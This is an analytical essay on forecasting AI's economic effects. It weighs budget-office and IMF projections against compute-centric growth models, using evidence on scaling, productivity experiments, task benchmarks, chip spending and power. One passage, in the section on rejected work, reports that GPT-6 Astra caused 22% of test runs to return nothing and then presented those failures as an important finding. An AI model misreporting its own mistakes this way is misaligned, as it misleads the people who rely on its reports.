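Agent World's lead over Tool World depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of compute can support, and Sytsma's range for this number spans a factor of a thousand. He also assumes that developers have solved AI safety and that the economy adjusts without friction, so the results are closer to an upper bound than a forecast. Capability may not explain the whole gap, because Tool World covers both a future in which AI cannot replace people and one in which governments don't allow it to.

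### Official forecasts in 2026

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares the forecasts behind the US federal budget, has to publish a central path. CBO (2025) projects output with a standard growth model that takes a projected path for total factor productivity (TFP) as an input, so AI enters as an adjustment to that path. In the February 2026 baseline, CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI, partly offsetting the effect of an ageing population. According to Fortune (2026), AI makes output 1% higher by 2036 than it would otherwise have been, which matches the 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year in CBO's forecast.

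CBO attributes that gain to "the generative AI applications currently in production", as quoted by Quartz, and expects it to be gradual because firms take years to fit such technology into their work. The forecast is therefore based on today's products spreading through the economy. CBO is uncertain whether AI will speed up the development of new products and tasks or only keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades.

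CBO varies productivity directly in its alternative forecasts, without specifying what AI would have to do to cause the change. In one of eight published in 2025, annual productivity growth is 0.5 percentage points higher, and federal debt reaches 113% of GDP by 2055 instead of 156%. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) connects this result to AI, although CBO did not attribute the faster growth to AI alone.

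The International Monetary Fund (IMF) mostly treats AI as a matter of investment and financial risk. In its April *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the IMF says disappointing AI profits could cut investment and trigger a fall in financial markets, but AI could also lift activity further. The report's adverse and severe scenarios cover energy prices and financial conditions. By July, the IMF regarded the AI investment boom as a cushion against the economic damage from war in the Middle East, according to *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF* (Asoodani, 2026).

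The IMF also held a scenario exercise on AI in December 2025. The resulting note, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls for treating AI as more than a standard technology shock, but concludes that growth will depend less on the abilities of the best systems than on how fast and how widely AI spreads. That is plausible for the next few years, or if the possible capability paths are close together. It is much less plausible across Korinek and Suh's scenarios, where growth is 18% if full automation arrives in five years and 2% if it never does.

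For central banks, the best evidence is staff research, which Cunningham summarises. A paper from the European Central Bank applies Acemoglu's method to the euro area and gets about 0.3 points of TFP growth a year. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assume 1.5 points a year for a decade, taken from earlier estimates, and study the effects on output and inflation. One of those estimates is an illustrative scenario from Baily and colleagues' essay, so such a scenario can become an assumption in a central-banking model. Neither paper derives future capability from compute.

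### Reasons for a cautious central path

CBO has good reason to choose a low number because it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, which unlikely extremes barely affect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance to growth of 18% a year and an 85% chance to growth of 1.9%. The probability-weighted average is 4.3%, but the median is 1.9%. A forecaster who takes explosive growth seriously could therefore publish almost the same central path as one who dismisses it.

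Overestimating growth is also harder to correct than underestimating it. The Trump administration expects growth of 3.0% a year and CBO expects 1.8%, according to the think tank AEI. If Congress planned for 3.0% and got 1.8%, the economy would be 11% smaller than planned after ten years, and governments find it hard to withdraw tax cuts and spending they have already promised. If growth came in higher than planned, Congress could spend the extra revenue later.

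Higher growth might also help the budget less than expected. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate that an exceptional, AI-driven rise in productivity could reduce the annual deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036. But people might live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers might need support, and income might shift from wages to capital, which would lower the average tax rate. These and other effects, such as higher interest rates, could cancel more than half of the improvement. CBO expects a deficit of 6.7% of GDP in 2036, so a large deficit would remain.

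Recent data give little reason to raise the forecast. US labour productivity grew by about 2.5% over the year to the first quarter of 2026. But Luck points out in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% after adjustment for how hard firms worked their existing staff and equipment.

All this supports a low central estimate, but not the assumption that AI will stop improving. A central projection to 2036 should include a moderate amount of AI progress. Assuming low growth also isn't cautious for every part of the budget, because a budget office that plans only for slow change may underestimate the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs to AI.

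In a July 2026 working paper, Dynan, Elmendorf (a former CBO director) and Sheiner examine the federal budget under four AI scenarios instead of a single extrapolation. According to The Center Square, the scenarios range from broad productivity gains to large and permanent job losses. The three economists especially favour policies that would work reasonably well in all four.

### Scenarios without probabilities

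An obvious objection to scenarios is that they don't provide a forecast. A finance minister who is told that growth might be 2% or 18% still doesn't know how much to borrow.

One reply is that modelers can take the probabilities from surveys that use scenarios, such as the Chicago Fed's. A reader who disagrees can substitute other odds without rebuilding the economic model. In a single forecast, views about AI are hard to separate from views about the economy.

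Some decisions also need less than a full set of probabilities. Sytsma calculates that to justify staying in Tool World until 2045, the benefits missing from his model, such as greater safety, would have to be worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. A government can compare that threshold with its own estimate of the danger, though making that estimate still requires some probabilities.

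These replies work less well when a policy helps in one scenario and does harm in another. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation late in the baseline AGI scenario would keep wages growing, but would eventually sacrifice almost all of the output that full automation makes possible. Whether to prepare for that scenario depends on how likely it is. Choosing scenarios also conveys a judgement about likelihood, even if the modeller doesn't intend it to. Readers may well take "baseline AGI" to be the expected case, although its date is only the later end of one researcher's guessed range.

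### A path that ignores investment

The compute-centric objection is that a fixed path leaves out the feedback from output to AI investment, which *GATE* includes.

The feedback from output to compute hardly matters when AI's effect on output is small. If AI raises output by 1% by 2036, as CBO expects, and developers spend a fixed share of output on chips, they will buy about 1% more chips. With compute doubling every six months, that brings any milestone forward by less than three days. Even if output grew 18% a year for ten years, to about five times its initial level, the milestone would come little more than a year sooner. The effect is larger if compute grows more slowly, and much larger if investors respond to success with AI by spending a bigger share of output on it.

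A scenario can include part of this loop. Sytsma's simulated economies spend a fixed share of GDP on compute, between 0.3% and 10%, so they can run more AI agents as they get richer. But how much work each agent can do is set at the start of a run, and extra compute never makes the agents more capable. A modeller can also use a faster capability path to represent strong feedback and a slower one to represent weak feedback.

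Capability scenarios work as long as each capability path is consistent with the economy assumed alongside it. In the IMF's downside case, investors lose faith in AI profits and cut their spending, so a modeller would have to lower the capability path by hand. To decide by how much, the modeller would need some rule connecting spending on compute to what AI can do.

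## Whether more compute yields economically useful capability

Scaling laws are the best-tested rules linking compute to performance, but they describe only how well a model predicts the next word. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model reads a vast amount of text and gives each possible next word a probability. Its error, or *loss*, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. The loss for a word is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 0.11 if it was 90%.

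As compute grows, the loss falls along a curve of the form

loss = *E* + *a* / *C*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *C* is training compute and *E* is the error that remains however large the model gets, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate the constants *a* and *b* from smaller models. The exponent *b* is small. If it were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the avoidable part of the loss by 11%, and halving that part would take about a million times as much.

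Loss falls very regularly as compute grows, but the curve doesn't show which tasks a model can automate. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a fall of 11% could come from better legal reasoning or from a better memory for place names. Most work also requires many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a 50-step job 36% of the time. At 99% it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95%. Steady improvement can therefore make a system that was too unreliable to use reliable over a short part of the curve, but the loss doesn't show where this will happen for a particular job.

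Scaling laws give compute-centric forecasters good reason to expect that models will keep improving as compute grows, but they can't supply the rule *GATE* uses to map compute to automated tasks. Economists need experiments on paid work for that.

### Professionals with thirteen models

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments on this question. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports the first, in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with no AI. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and they earned 16.1% more per minute. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the rest.

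In a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) studied more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers who had passed a screening that rejected about 90% of applicants. Merali again randomly assigned each participant to one of 13 models or to none. Participants did tasks from their own profession, such as evaluating vendor contracts or interpreting a statistical test, and took about 26 minutes per task on average. They earned $15 a task, or $30 if an experienced colleague graded the result at least 5 out of 7.

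People earned 81% more base pay per minute with any of the models than without AI. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. A tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6%, but this estimate is imprecise. If compute made no difference, chance would produce a result at least that far from zero about 31% of the time.

Merali uses the two estimates to split an 8.3% annual improvement between compute and algorithms. Training compute grew about sixfold a year across the models in the experiment, which accounts for 4.8 percentage points. Merali attributes the other 3.5 points to algorithms, although that remainder includes anything else that changed over time, such as users getting better at working with AI. The split is therefore 58% compute and 42% algorithms, though the paper's abstract gives 56% and 44%. Because the compute estimate is so uncertain, either split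 is only a rough guess.

The yearly trend is evidence against forecasts that assume a constant saving per task. But the yearly gain is small relative to the growth in effective compute, which has recently been about tenfold a year.

Compute had a much clearer effect on what the models produced alone. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali had graders score the models' unaided answers. Each tenfold increase in compute added about half a point on the seven-point scale, and the best models averaged more than 6, while people without AI averaged 3.5. But people who worked with a model scored about 4.3 regardless of which model they had, improving the weak models' drafts and making the strong models' drafts worse. A participant with one of the best models would probably have earned the bonus by submitting its draft unchanged.

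This matters for the choice of forecasting method because the two sides rely on different measurements. Acemoglu's estimate of the saving per task comes from people working with AI, and the quality of their work didn't improve with compute. *GATE* models machines that replace people, so the scores for AI working unaided are more relevant to it. If firms learn to leave good AI drafts unedited, they can get gains that don't show up in experiments on assisted workers. But a high grade on a half-hour written exercise is weak evidence that AI could replace a firm's consultant.

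On tasks that also required tools, such as making a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the yearly improvement was smaller and could have been zero. That result is now dated because participants used a plain text chatbot with few tools, and by 2026 agents were operating computers directly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6% of tasks in one computer-use test, taking about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes per task.

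A small pilot suggests that newer models can also cut the time people need for a task by far more than 8% a year. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a script for training AI models run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up between models released less than a year apart. But the pilot covered only one programming task, and progress on it was unusually easy to measure because anyone could time the script.

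Merali puts the experimental results into Acemoglu's formula and gets a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's own figure. Much of the difference is unrelated to scaling. Merali drops the assumption that only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating, arguing that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage. Merali also enters the increase in speed where the formula uses the share of labour that AI saves. The two are almost equal for small gains, but a person who works 2.75 times as fast has a 175% increase in speed and saves only 64% of the labour.

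| Version of the calculation | With the models in the experiment | With a decade of further progress |
|---|---|---|
| Merali's inputs | 9.2% | 19.9% |
| Labour saved instead of extra speed | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| Labour saved, and 23% of tasks worth automating | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The 23% is probably too low for office work, so a fair estimate on these inputs lies between the last two rows. In both, ten years of further progress adds about two percentage points or less in total. But this is weak evidence about what better AI would do, because the calculation still assumes that AI will only ever affect the same fifth of the economy.

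### Six thousand office tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered 6,648 different tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, whereas Merali's participants did only a handful. They started from O\*NET, the database behind the exposure ratings, and kept tasks that involve text and for which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. They collected realistic examples of these tasks, gave each to five of 41 models, and asked people with experience of the work to rate the answers from 1 to 9. An answer passed if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without edits.

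Across all the models, 60% of answers passed, and 27% were better than an average worker's. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' pass rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate a rise of 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is also roughly the gain per tenfold increase. This is the most direct evidence that AI is getting better at a broad range of paid work, and an economist who had assumed that AI's abilities would stay at their early 2024 level would have missed the improvement.

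This percentage measures something different from the one in *GATE*'s default curve, which adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do with each tenfold rise. A model with a 70% pass rate has not automated 70% of the work, because an employer who can't tell which 30% of the answers are bad has to check all of them.

Mertens and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI progress is sudden or gradual. If AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, a small improvement suddenly makes many longer tasks feasible, which they call a crashing wave. They found a much gentler slope. Making a task ten times as long lowered the pass rate by less than 7 percentage points from its average of 60%. The slope they calculate from METR's software tasks implies that the same change would lower it from 60% to about 34%. Outside software, AI seems to improve a little on everything at once.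 That favours forecasts in which economic growth picks up gradually, and it is hard to reconcile with a model in which growth rises from 3% to 23% within two or three years.

The tests were easier than real jobs in one respect, because the prompt contained every fact the model needed and the answer could be at most 700 words, so the model never had to search files, use other software or ask a colleague a question. If the trend continues, models will pass 88% to 97% of such tasks by 2030, depending on their length. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an especially fast scenario because they doubt compute can keep growing at its recent rate.

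### From minutes to a working week

METR's time horizon has risen far more sharply. METR times skilled people on software tasks that a computer can mark, then fits a curve to find the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, called the 50% horizon. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), shows the trend continuing. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

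At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, about as fast as effective compute has been growing. This is the best piece of evidence for the compute-centric view, and statisticians have looked for faults in it.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its own analysis, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

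Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal gains in capability, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Since the horizon has kept doubling well past 30 minutes, the plot may, if anything, understate recent progress on software.

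The bigger question is whether METR's time-horizon results apply outside software. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work. The people in its comparison knew nothing about the project beforehand, so they resemble a new contractor more than an established employee. The tasks are also tidier than real work, and agents did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with time horizons at very different levels.

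Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on AI's use in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the estimated length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If OpenAI's figure grew as fast as the estimates, it would reach their current level in five doublings, or about 18 months. But according to Naam, it grew much more slowly between June and October 2026.

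In its November update, METR started to include research tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### High scores and rejected work

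The contrast is even sharper between the hardest benchmarks and ordinary office work. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People could solve all of them, and the best models scored under 1%. By early September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 99.9%, along with 98% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Even the lower score is a rise of more than 69 percentage points in eight months, and no forecast built on a fixed list of abilities could have allowed for it.

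In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from Epoch AI employees' jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague's work. The two best models met 65% of those standards, and every piece of work would have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

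A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models reached the staff standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. Results look worse in other tests of long projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes projects that would take people several weeks, with the relevant facts scattered through thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On another benchmark, which scores work by whether a client would pay for it, the leading agent scored 4.17% in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*.

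Such low scores are poor evidence that AI is far from doing the work. Suppose a job has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It then meets all ten about 1% of the time. If the chance for each is 82%, that rises to 14%, and at 95% it rises to 60%. An all-or-nothing score therefore stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly, as with the 50-step job. Real mistakes tend to cluster, and the last few requirements may be the hardest, as Hong and colleagues point out, so this arithmetic is not a reliable way to predict when the climb will happen.

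Models score higher when the work is clearly defined. In 2025 Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. The best models were approaching the experts' quality, and performance was improving roughly linearly over time. Epoch AI expects progress on tests like this to go along with real usefulness, but argues that even a high score would mean people delegating more work to AI rather than whole professions running without people.

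I don't think either set of results is the true measure. The benchmarks show that AI can acquire abilities within months that hardly any economist had listed. The staff tests show that forecasters can't use a fixed rate to convert those gains into automated jobs, a conversion that compute-centric models have to make.

### What more training now buys

The mismatch arises partly because developers have changed how they use extra compute since 2024. They still pretrain large models on text, but they also rely heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This works very well for mathematics and programming but is much harder to apply to work that is hard to learn in Acemoglu's sense, such as choosing a research direction.

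Developers also let models work for longer before answering. Capability then depends on running costs as well as fixed costs, since a firm can get better answers by paying more for each one. A test score therefore has little economic meaning without the time or money spent to achieve it.

The shift did not break the overall trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but progress on METR's tasks was about 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jump. Forecasters who extended the earlier trend were more accurate than those who expected a sharp speedup or slowdown.

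Effective compute is harder to define when a new training method helps some kinds of work more than others. Suppose a method improves programming as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would, but improves editing only as much as a threefold increase would. Effective compute has then risen a hundredfold for programming but only threefold for editing.

Models with similar overall scores can differ on particular kinds of work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software (164 to 167). Their successors are roughly level on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own office work.

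Mertens and colleagues found that larger models beat smaller ones mostly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length. In *GATE*, however, a tenfold larger training run and a tenfold better algorithm are interchangeable. If a model's size and newness are even rough proxies for training compute and algorithmic quality, *GATE* is wrong about long tasks, which include much of the most valuable work.

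A single index can still plausibly indicate how fast AI is advancing across text-based work in general, since newer models improved in nearly all the groups of occupations that Mertens and colleagues studied. But it is a bad guide to which tasks come next. A compute-centric model would be more believable with at least two curves, one for work that a computer can check and a slower one for work that needs a person's judgement, although only the first has much data behind it.

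Compute could also raise output without making AI any more capable. With twice the compute, developers can run twice as many copies of the same model, as Epoch AI points out. If they also use the extra compute to train a better model, output can more than double, as long as prices hold up. So economists have a reason to include the stock of chips in a macroeconomic model even if they doubt every projection of AI capability.

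### Use without profit

AI raises measured output only when firms make money from it or produce more with it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day.

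McKinsey's 37% is the share of companies with an effect, so it would stay the same even if the effect doubled at each of them. Competition can also force companies to pass the gains on to customers, so the gains never appear as profit. Still, the models of 2026 are much better than those of 2025, and strikingly little of that improvement shows up in these figures.

A more careful measurement comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to employment records. Chatbots were already widespread and most employers encouraged them, but the economic effects were minimal. The study predates agents that can work alone for hours, so it is better evidence of how slowly chatbots changed pay and jobs than of what current systems will do.

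This evidence supports forecasters who expect little extra growth in the next few years, but it does not show that capability has stopped mattering. One reason for the lag is price. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that for many tasks the strongest model is already not worth its price. A firm that only needs routine emails, for example, gets no more value from a model that can prove theorems than from last year's model.

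The other reason is that AI output needs checking. As long as a person has to find and fix the mistakes, an employer saves some time but keeps the employee, and the saving may be too small to notice in the accounts. Once the output is reliably good enough, the employer can hand the task over entirely. In 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task from its test and partly automated it in its daily work.

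## Whether compute growth can be projected a decade ahead

Even if economists knew exactly how many tasks each tenfold rise in effective compute automates, they would still need to know how much effective compute there will be in 2036. Compute-centric models calculate this by multiplying spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Small errors in the growth rates compound. After ten years, threefold annual growth produces about six times as much compute as 2.5-fold growth.

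### Chips and spending

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) adds up the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. The quarterly total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is too weak to rule out chance or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

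Better chips account for a little under half of the recent growth. Epoch AI divides the performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, and finds that from 2023 to 2025 a dollar bought 49% more performance each year (90% interval: 36% to 66%). Dividing the total annual growth factor of 2.5 by 1.49 leaves spending growth of about 68% a year. Epoch AI's sales estimates show a similar rise in chip spending, from $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about 76% a year. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year.

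Price-performance improves in spurts. It rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A decade covers several chip generations, so the average is a better guide than any single year. If price-performance grows by 49% a year, the price of computing falls by a third annually, while Acemoglu considered a 10% fall in the cost of using AI to be aggressive.

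Counting operations can also understate what new chips can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, mainly because newer chips suit that work better. Epoch AI expects this pace to slow. A model that converts operations into digital workers at a fixed rate would have left out more than half of the increase in agent capacity.

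Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Some of that growth came from training for longer. Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data, explained in a 2025 Epoch AI podcast that runs can't keep getting longer. They already last months, and a developer that trains for longer delays its product and misses the better chips and algorithms that arrive in the meantime. Without longer runs, growth is 2.5-fold to threefold a year. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, from 2025, although developers often don't disclose how much compute they used.

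A developer can also expand its compute faster than the world total grows by taking a larger share of the chips, but not indefinitely. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a developer with a tenth of the world's AI compute expanded fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would own the entire supply within five years. Growth in the total supply is therefore a safer starting point for a ten-year forecast.

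Financial analysts expect spending to level off much sooner. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the largest cloud companies spent $416 billion in 2025. The consensus forecast is $777 billion for 2026 and $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. That is average growth of about 11% a year from 2026 to 2030.

### Algorithms

Epoch AI can count chips, but researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same score. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho says the guess might change from one day to the next. The guess includes gains from better training data and from training after pretraining, both of which many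 studies measure poorly or leave out.

Several published estimates of algorithmic progress are near threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets one by taking the falling price of using open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale, gets higher but broadly consistent estimates. The agreement may be accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some of the threefold figures describe training and others describe running a finished model, which developers can make cheaper by different means than they use for training.

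Compounding makes this uncertainty very large. In the table, the rates for chips and algorithms are the ends of the two intervals above, and those for spending are the analysts' consensus and the recent trend.

| Input | Slow | Fast | Increase after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 11% a year | 70% a year | 3 to 200 times |
| Hardware price-performance | 36% a year | 66% a year | 22 to 160 times |
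| Algorithmic efficiency | 2-fold a year | 50-fold a year | 1,000 to 10<sup>17</sup> times |

Ho's interval describes the current rate, and fiftyfold annual gains are unlikely to last a decade. But in *GATE*, the largest training run of early 2025 is 10.8 powers of ten short of what full automation requires. At the slow end of the interval, better algorithms would cover three of those powers of ten in ten years. At the fast end, they would cover all 10.8 in under seven years if *GATE* did not cap gains from algorithms at 10,000-fold.

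The gains from better algorithms may also depend on compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small model and found that together these features improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten. They then trained models of many sizes using both the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

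Extending these curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes become more valuable as compute grows, so progress can look rapid without any new discovery. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, successive models improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

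The extrapolation covers a more than 10,000-fold increase in compute, from experiments that used less than 10<sup>18</sup> operations to 2023 training runs that used more than 10<sup>22</sup>. The study also ends before the recent growth of reinforcement learning. Ho thinks both scale and better data matter, and notes that AI improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

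Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) supports the emphasis on data. Patel and Han combined each year's public training recipes with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they raised efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, again at very small scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones can absorb poor text without much harm. Most of the collections were also drawn from the same web crawl, which developers can't keep refining forever.

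A ten-year forecast changes a great deal if algorithmic progress depends on the size of training runs. Suppose growth in training compute slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, after a period in which algorithms improved threefold a year. If algorithms keep improving at that pace, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year, and after ten years it is about a hundred times smaller than in the first case. In *GATE*, algorithmic progress depends on research spending and not on the size of training runs, so the model would understate how much a chip shortage slows growth in effective compute.

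### Extending the spending trend

Suppose companies spend $450 billion a year on AI infrastructure, a little more than the largest cloud companies spent on everything in 2025, and increase it by 60% a year. In about 12 years they would be spending $110 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year.

The latest figures bring that date closer. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year. These totals include some spending on things other than AI, but they leave out many other buyers of chips.

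| Starting point | Annual growth | Years to 10% of world output | Years to all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 billion | 60% | 6.8 | 11.7 |
| $730 billion | 70% | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| $730 billion | 84% | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| $730 billion | 11% | 26 | 48 |

These calculations assume world output stays at $110 trillion. If output grew 3% a year, spending that rose 70% a year would overtake it after ten years instead of nine and a half. A model that covers a decade must therefore let the trend slow, or let AI raise output enough to pay for that spending.

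If spending stopped growing, the compute capacity added each year would grow only as fast as price-performance improves. After ten years it would be 54 times as large as now, instead of about 9,500 times if the current trend continued. On *GATE*'s default curve, a difference of that size in effective compute corresponds to automating about a third of all tasks. But the analysts who expect spending to level off have a poor recent record. Their consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

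Faster economic growth can make the trend last longer, but not indefinitely. Once AI investment takes as large a share of output as people will accept, it can grow only as fast as output. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, output grows 18% a year, far below the trend's 70%. *GATE*'s planner starts by spending $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output, so the share has little room left to rise.

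Edelman disagrees most with *GATE*'s treatment of investment and proposes a different rule. Investors who don't know whether AI deserves billions or trillions avoid betting everything at once, and instead invest perhaps ten times what AI earns now. Construction also slows as it gets bigger, so the first tenfold expansion takes one year, the second takes two, and so on. Edelman calls these numbers very approximate. They give a 10,000-fold expansion in ten years, about the same as steady growth of 2.5-fold a year, but the next tenfold expansion would take another five years. On these numbers, a modeller who extrapolated the growth rate of the first few years would greatly overestimate growth in the second decade.

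### Power, parts, money and consent

AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also reports that since August 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for electrical power every ten. Computing per watt has therefore improved by a little over 40% a year. If total computing grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency kept improving at that rate, AI would use 75% more electricity each year. Starting from 30 gigawatts, it would need about 8,000 gigawatts after ten years, more than twice the average output of all the world's power stations today. The growth in electricity use therefore becomes impossible to sustain at about the same time as the growth in spending.

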